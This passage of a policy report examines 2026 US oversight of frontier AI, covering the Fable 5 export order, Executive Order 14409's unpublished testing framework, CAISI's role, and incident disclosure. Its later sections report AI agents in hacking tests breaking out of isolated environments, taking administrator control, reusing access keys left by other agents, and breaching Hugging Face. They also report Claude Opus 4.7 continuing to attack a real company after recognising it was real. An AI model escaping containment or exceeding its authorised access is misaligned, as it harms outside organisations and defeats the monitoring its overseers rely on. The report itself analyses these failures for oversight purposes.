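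The rule also makes the result depend heavily on one judgement. If a reviewer gave Amazon's finding 1 for capability gain instead of 0, the other three scores would also count, and at least one of them would probably be high. Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain. The scale would have made that clear to them, but someone would still have had to test the technique on harder tasks to settle it.

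Measuring against existing tools also means that a jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a lower severity rating when a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, because attackers could use that model instead. Even if each rating is right, safeguards could let through more and more as public models improve, without anyone deciding that they should.

Anthropic has presented the scale as an early draft and invited criticism. It has since used similar language in the system card for Fable 5.1, where it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". A shared scale will be more useful if governments also accept it and someone other than the developer can do the scoring.

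### Where the arrangement failed

The government had good reasons to worry. The underlying model wrote working attacks far more often than the best model Anthropic had previously offered to the public. UK AISI had already got partway through the safeguards and was still trying to get further. The warning came from Amazon, which has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success but also develops competing models.

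Leaving a dangerous model online would also have been a worse mistake than pausing a safe one for a few days. With a needless pause, Anthropic would have lost sales and defenders would have lost a useful tool. But attackers could have used a dangerous model to find flaws in other people's software, and they would have kept that knowledge after the model went offline. Anthropic itself believes that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. These are good arguments for a short pause while CAISI checked the finding, and Anthropic might have avoided the order by agreeing to one.

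These arguments give weaker support to an order that covered every foreigner in the world and set no public test for lifting it. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases would stop. The warning was self-interested but had some basis, because UK AISI had reliably got past other models' safeguards.

The deeper problem was that Anthropic and the administration used different standards. Anthropic focused on safeguards, accepting that people would find some jailbreaks and aiming to make them narrow or very expensive. An administration official described a standard based on ability, telling Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Fable 5 could therefore meet Anthropic's standard and fail the administration's, however good its safeguards were. Nobody had published the administration's standard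 before the release, and Anthropic launched the model believing that officials had no objection.

There was also no agreed process for handling late findings. In 2025, CAISI reported the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent directly to OpenAI, which fixed them quickly. With Fable 5, executives phoned senior officials, who gave Anthropic verbal evidence and a deadline. Anthropic was best placed to fix the flaw but among the last to learn the details, and on the day of the order it was still working out which report had prompted it.

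Finally, the government did not publicly explain its decision. Anthropic announced the order on June 12, and Bloomberg published the text of the letter on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Without a public explanation, other developers could not tell what would get their own models withdrawn. Outsiders also could not judge whether the order was related to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to using export controls selectively against a company that is out of favour.

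Rasser proposes a new agency that could respond in ways between doing nothing and switching a model off. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and closer monitoring, and a more serious one limited access or temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

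Amazon's finding would have called for a patch if judged by Anthropic's evidence, but might have justified an emergency order if judged by the government's. The agency would have had to decide quickly whose evidence was better. Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has already tested many of these models but has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024.

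## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished US testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline. The order gave officials until August 1 to design a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most capable models before release. Officials finished on time, but the administration refuses to publish the framework.

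### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the process:

1. Officials create a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults several other officials first.
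3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

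The section's final clause states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A developer could ignore all five steps without violating the order.

That clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the order's text, even if the action weakened the idea of a voluntary system.

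CAISI, which by then had testing agreements with five large developers, does not appear in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, developers should submit models 30 days before they plan to give them to other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes this correctly. Many accounts, including an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, instead count the 30 days back from public release. The confusion may come from an earlier draft, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described in May, under which developers would have shared models at least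 90 days before public release.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. Under the common reading, the government would also get access on September 1. Under the order, its access could start on August 2, 30 days before the banks and power companies get the model and 60 days before the public does.

The order's "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework. The order doesn't set the length of the gap between the partners' access and the public's, and Section 3 gives the government no say in when that gap ends.

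### A test of hacking and nothing else

The benchmark covers only what the order calls "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon, or at automating AI research, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good enough at hacking. Both risks are among the most common concerns in the company policies METR compared. The benchmark also does not measure alignment, so a model's tendency to deceive its users or break out of a test would not bring it under the framework.

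A hacking test may catch many of the models that are dangerous in other ways, because the strongest models tend to be strong at most things. Once officials have access, they could also test for any other risk. But the order does not call for those tests, and it assigns no role to CAISI, which does test for biological and chemical risks. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

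The same briefing warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if officials draw the definition too narrowly or if the review is too short to find problems. It adds that a successful programme would make the government's own systems more attractive to attackers, because they would hold more sensitive details about models.

### GPT-5.6 and the first approvals

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a version of this process in June, five weeks before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone at launch, but after it showed the government its plans and the model's abilities, officials asked the company to start with a small group. On June 26, OpenAI announced a "limited preview" of the model's three versions for trusted partners and said it expected a general release in the coming weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change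 "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were about 20 companies and that the government had approved them. Government records that came to light in October support the claim that the government approved the partners. They include messages to AI companies that identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, but the public description of the messages does not identify the model.

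According to OpenAI, the government supported a wider launch soon afterwards unless the extra testing raised concerns. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, twelve days after the preview began. It is not publicly known what officials tested in that time or whether they found anything.

Section 3 of the order gives officials early access and a role in choosing partners. With GPT-5.6, officials also influenced when the model could move from those partners to the public, a second stage that the order does not mention. OpenAI agreed, but it did so two weeks after the government had taken Anthropic's best models offline, and it had no published threshold or deadline to cite if it wanted to object.

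### What is known about the framework

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, officials went through the final version with a group that reportedly also included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even these companies have had to rely on memory.

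Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to the press. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 gave the fullest description:

| Subject | What the framework reportedly says | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean, and how they relate to the NSA's threshold |
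| Open models | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them after release | Whether officials will bring them in later |
| Security | Developers keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it | How much of the developer's own work can continue |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who is in charge |
| Trusted partners | Some organisations get early access | Who they are, and whether foreign governments can qualify |

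The definition of a frontier model causes the most trouble. One source told Axios that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they had made one. This may work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose new models are often the best in the world, but it is less helpful for a company slightly behind them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on September 9, reported that people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. A White House official replied that work with companies to implement the framework was continuing. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model caused before release.

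Leaving out open models, which anyone can download, makes sense as a way to keep American companies competitive with Chinese ones. But it also limits what the framework can achieve, because the government cannot recall a downloaded model. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to these models. Fortune (2026) reported that some makers of open models feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

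The reported limits on employees' access are more promising. For up to 30 days, they would provide one of the few government checks anywhere on internal deployment. Officials have also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible, which makes the government's results more likely to apply to the model people use. But it also means the limits would start only after a long period of internal use. They could also backfire if they kept the developer's safety staff from fixing a flaw that officials had just found.

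Keeping the document private may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

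### The lawsuit over the documents

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a software-vulnerability clearinghouse created by the same executive order. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

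Only the Office of the National Cyber Director responded to the substance of the request within ten days, and it said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that hidden rules prevent the usual checks on government, because Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review actions they cannot identify, and a company that officials turn down cannot find out why.

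The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two of the people involved. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it would withhold every record it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list:

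| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within government |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

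The government's national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's description of the framework in August as unclassified, because the exemption it cited applies to properly classified information. Agencies can sometimes classify a document after writing it, so the two positions may be compatible, but the government would then have to explain what changed. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds were valid.

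The government said it took the names on its list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies proposed candidates and officials decided whom to clear. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the scheme's legal authority, the government pointed to the unpublished draft of an executive order. The agencies may have other legal advice that their search did not find, but they have not identified a law passed by Congress that sets up such a review.

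### Is this a licensing system?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before acting and penalises those that act without it. Critics of the administration think events since June have created both the requirement and the penalty. OpenAI waited for the go-ahead before its broad launch, and Anthropic lost access to its own market after it declined to withdraw a model. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. It says officials now determine the standards, the first users and the release date of the most capable models.

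People who usually disagree with that think tank have reached the same conclusion. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to pass. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

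Much of this concern is about favouritism. A company with early access to the best model can find flaws in its own software before criminals do and get ahead of its competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warns that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party getting a new model before an election while the other has to wait. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out because the names and the criteria are both secret.

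The administration's answer is in the order itself, which makes the framework voluntary, disclaims any licensing requirement in Section 3, and rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening. Defenders of the framework can add that OpenAI agreed to a request, that the Fable order used a separate law, and that both companies' models reached the public within weeks. The president has also said he is avoiding compulsory rules because the country must not restrict its companies so much that it falls behind China.

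This answer describes the law correctly but doesn't fully account for companies' incentives. In June, an official demanded that every Mythos-level model go through the administration, which amounts to compulsory review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source familiar with the later discussions, who said the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". After what happened to Fable 5, a developer has reason to think that losing the government's favour would harm its business.

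No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under the finished framework, so the penalty for refusing is unknown. For the few American companies with the strongest closed models, the arrangement already works much like a licence, but without the usual protections. An aircraft manufacturer can read the FAA's standards before it designs a plane and challenge a refusal afterwards, whereas a developer that delays a launch because an official asked it to has no formal decision to appeal.

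The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the executive a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Several bills in Congress have begun to address the subject.

The framework's secrecy also affects other countries. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because outsiders cannot check whether the White House's September request to withhold new models from UK AISI came from the framework.

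### CAISI's money, leaders and independence

CAISI has the most public experience of any US agency in testing these models, but it is poorly equipped to check the NSA's work or cover the risks that the benchmark leaves out. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The executive order provided no new funding for the work it assigned.

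The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, and removed him after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

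In the autumn the centre got its third name in less than two years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The new name need not change the centre's work, since CAISI kept testing for much the same risks after its first renaming. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, which is a more serious change. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing.

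Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Others think that direct access to the president's office could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

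CAISI was never independent of the administration in power. It belongs to the department that issued the Fable 5 order, and no law guarantees its existence. It was valuable because its technical staff could reach a conclusion before political officials decided what to do with it. If those staff report to the White House informally and publish nothing, outsiders can no longer compare the technical finding with the decision. This would matter a great deal in a case like Fable 5, where CAISI's reported view of the safeguards was hard to reconcile with the order.

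The government may still be able to test hacking ability well, because the NSA has deep expertise and resources that it does not disclose. The shortage is greater in testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that nobody has a standard way to do this. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake on the way, so a tester has to examine every step it took. This takes time and skilled people, and publishing the methods would help others improve them. In its voluntary accord with AI companies in September, the administration asked them to do much of the checking themselves.

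### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and make the final decision on whether a model meets it. Despite its expertise, the NSA could choose a benchmark that misses an important form of attack. It would then apply the flawed test to every new model, and no outside expert could notice the problem.

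The order's wording is less clear than the Federation suggests. It gives the director the decision on the threshold, but says only that developers can work with "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model meets it. The unpublished framework may specify who decides. It is also common for a regulator to both set a standard and judge whether it has been met. The FDA writes guidance on how to test medicines and then judges the results, but drug companies and independent scientists can read the guidance and dispute it. Giving the NSA both jobs is riskier because its standard is secret.

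The Federation proposes using outside assessors who already have security clearances. They would come from research centres that the government funds and other organisations run under contract, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres to assess models, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way.

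This would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The larger weakness is that the assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The Federation sees their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage. They would be well placed to find a technical error, but a centre that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its standard was wrong. Requiring some assessors to report to Congress as well would reduce that problem.

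### What needs to be secret

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself classified. Leaked tasks would inflate later scores and might reveal software flaws that the NSA knows about but has not disclosed. Semafor's *View* argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new abilities, for both attack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this head start private anyway. On this account, critics are wrong to compare the process with crash tests for cars, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

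That argument covers less than the administration has withheld. The pieces differ in how much harm publication could do:

| What is secret | Best reason for secrecy | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's tasks | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them | Few experts can check whether the tasks measure real hacking ability |
| The threshold | A developer could aim to score just below it | Developers cannot tell in advance which models are covered |
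| The names of trusted partners | Thieves would know whom to target for early access | Outsiders cannot detect favouritism |
| The framework's procedures | Some security arrangements could help an attacker | Companies outside the briefings cannot decide whether to take part |

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide than it seems. A number alone would be of little use to any developer, honest or dishonest, who could not see the tasks. A general description would help more. For example, if the NSA said it was concerned about models that could break into a well-defended network without human help, developers could test for that themselves, and the tasks could stay secret.

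Critics of the framework mostly accept this distinction. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says that officials should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. The Federation proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hospital or water company could then tell whether it qualified for early access without learning anything about the tests.

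## What companies found in 2026, and when they told governments

The White House framework applies when a developer offers a nearly finished model for review. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made some of the most important discoveries about their models at other times, mostly during their own tests. AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems, and researchers testing unreleased models found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic. In each case the company largely decided whom to tell and when.

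### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, the agents got onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they copied private code and some internal data. They were trying to solve their test tasks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and the test environment was meant to have no open route to the internet. No customer was using the models at the time. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release, while GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

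The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes a series of earlier warnings:

- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents getting onto the internet against the rules.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.
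- **July 5:** After an internal service failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and told the software's supplier about the flaw the next day. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.
- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again by a different route.
- **July 19:** Another alert began the investigation that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face on July 20.

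OpenAI's alarms had worked at least twice before the break-in. The company said the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and admitted that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew its agent was responsible for the hack. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that the company realised on July 16, when it read Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a worried customer. The difference matters because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

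The US government seems to have heard about the intrusion first from the victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement, and Reuters' sources said it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. OpenAI's description of its initial response names the security company CrowdStrike, METR and the research group Redwood Research, but no government agency.

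OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. It has since strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring of models' chain of thought to more training and testing. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But in June staff received an alert and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the extra monitoring.

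### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest was from April.

All three happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, which later tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they attacked real organisations as if these were part of the exercise.

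Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In each run, it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. It wrongly concluded that it was not on the real internet. The third model, an internal research version, broke into one company's application but stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

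Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational mistake than a failure of alignment, because its models' environment had been left open, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of theirs. This explains how Anthropic's models got onto the internet, but it is a weaker explanation of why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

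Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's report doesn't mention notifying a government. The company planned to monitor test transcripts more continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It was also discussing an outside review with METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training.

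### What a release test misses

A test before public release is meant to show whether a product is safe to sell, but the models in these incidents were running without a product's full protections. Both companies said the safeguards on their public models would have detected or blocked the behaviour. Although this is reassuring for customers, it also means that only the developer and its testing partners use some of the riskiest versions of a model.

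The OpenAI case shows how a release review can miss the model that causes the most harm. The review covered GPT-5.6, but most of the damage came from a model that was never going to be a product. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The same day, agents in its internal tests took administrator control of a service in its research network. On July 8, Axios reported that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and agents got back onto the internet.

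What one model leaves behind can also help another cause harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found access keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights. A tester who examined that model alone, in a clean environment, would have had no reason to expect this.

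In these cases the tests themselves caused the harm, so testing models earlier would not be enough. UK AISI's July incident also began in a routine test. If more organisations test dangerous abilities, containment can fail in more places. An inspector therefore needs to examine the test environment as well as the scores.

Short tests are also likely to miss rare events. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a tester who did 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one such event. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 70,000 runs. These figures are rough because the real runs used different models and set-ups, but they suggest why developers need to keep watching models after a test ends.

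### Who can watch a model in use

The developer usually has the best view of a model that runs on its own servers. It can read the model's reasoning, see which tools it used and find out whose account was involved. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra and Anthropic's 30-day store of business customers' data rely on this access. Nobody has a comparable view of a model that people download and run themselves.

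Even a developer sees only part of an incident. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, but could not tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had evidence of what its agents had done, but did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. The companies established the link on July 20 by comparing the login details the agents had taken. Victims cannot always provide evidence of their own. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

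A government could help by retesting models after release, as CAISI did when it found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It could also collect reports from developers and victims, match them and warn other companies, but only if companies report what they find. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that what policymakers and the public learn about the case depends on voluntary disclosure. It urges Congress to ask what internal rules, if any, OpenAI has for reporting such incidents to law enforcement or government.

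### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

Cryptography protects data by scrambling it so that only someone with the key can read it. Many common methods rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. If someone finds a faster way to solve them, the protection can fail even when the software works as designed.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses of this mathematical kind while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give exact dates. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the US "post-quantum" standards. These newer methods, designed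 to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared that China might steal it.

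It is unclear whether all the companies did so. According to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be continuing their tests. Their statement cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

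VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he does not name. If he is right, the government's control over releases extends well beyond Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

American officials had spoken publicly three days before the two companies did. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks that day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA as calling the discoveries, alongside advances in quantum computing,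 a "significant threat".

These messages are compatible. Replacing encryption across a large organisation can take years, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. But a hospital or bank that read both messages would have struggled to tell how quickly it needed to act.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to methods now in use. He would not identify those methods, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The centre kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by about the end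 of 2030. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Whitehouse wanted organisations that could move faster to do so.

### Delays and duties

| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's three incidents | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models were being used | Internal hacking tests | Hacking tests with an outside partner | Internal tests of unreleased models |
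| When it happened | Hugging Face break-in, July 11 to 13 | From April | "In recent months" |
| When the company noticed | Alert on July 19; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 24 | Exact dates withheld |
| When it told those affected | July 20 | July 27, though it had not reached one organisation by July 30 | No separate notice; US agencies warned the public on December 2 |
| When it told a government | No date in its account of its response | No notice mentioned in its report | "Promptly"; private talks since the summer |
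| When it told the public | July 21 | July 30 | December 5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the victims within a few days of identifying the intrusions, but most of the delay came before that. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident. Reporting deadlines like those in some state laws can shorten only the time between discovering a problem and reporting it. A company that rarely checks its records could meet every deadline and still leave victims uninformed for months.

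No law clearly required any of these disclosures. Anthropic's report cites no legal obligation, and OpenAI said it shared its findings because it thought the wider community should learn from them. Some European and American rules require reports of serious AI incidents, but whether they apply depends on how each defines serious harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

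The cryptographic findings fit existing arrangements even less well. Under Executive Order 14409, the government invites developers to submit models, but Section 3 doesn't require them to report what a model has discovered. Anthropic's promises to the government after the Fable 5 dispute covered jailbreaks, safeguards and threat reports, but not mathematical discoveries made with its own models. The companies probably told the government about the weaknesses because they thought it should know, and perhaps also because they had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

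### Confidential notice or public disclosure

Early, confidential notice gives defenders time to act before attackers know what to look for. This is normal practice for software flaws, and OpenAI followed it in July when it privately told its supplier about the flaw its agents had used. The case is stronger for cryptography, because repairs take much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. If they published a working method now, anyone with a store of stolen data could try it, and nobody could take the method back. Officials may also know from secret intelligence whether another country is close to the same discovery.

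*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the harm of keeping the public uninformed. By December 4, NIST, which is responsible for civilian cryptography standards, had issued one short statement. It named no affected methods and seemed to address only separate research that Anthropic had already published. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy. Other people relied on inference and rumour, and he feared that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that cost more and could take important systems offline.

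Soghoian also questions whether the NSA should have so much influence over disclosure, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use, organisations lost years they could have spent preparing. There is no public evidence that it did. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

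Public disclosure of the intrusions had a clear benefit. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. A confidential report to a government agency could have had the same effect only if the agency had quickly warned other developers. OpenAI could also have told the public what happened without publishing details that would help someone repeat the attack.

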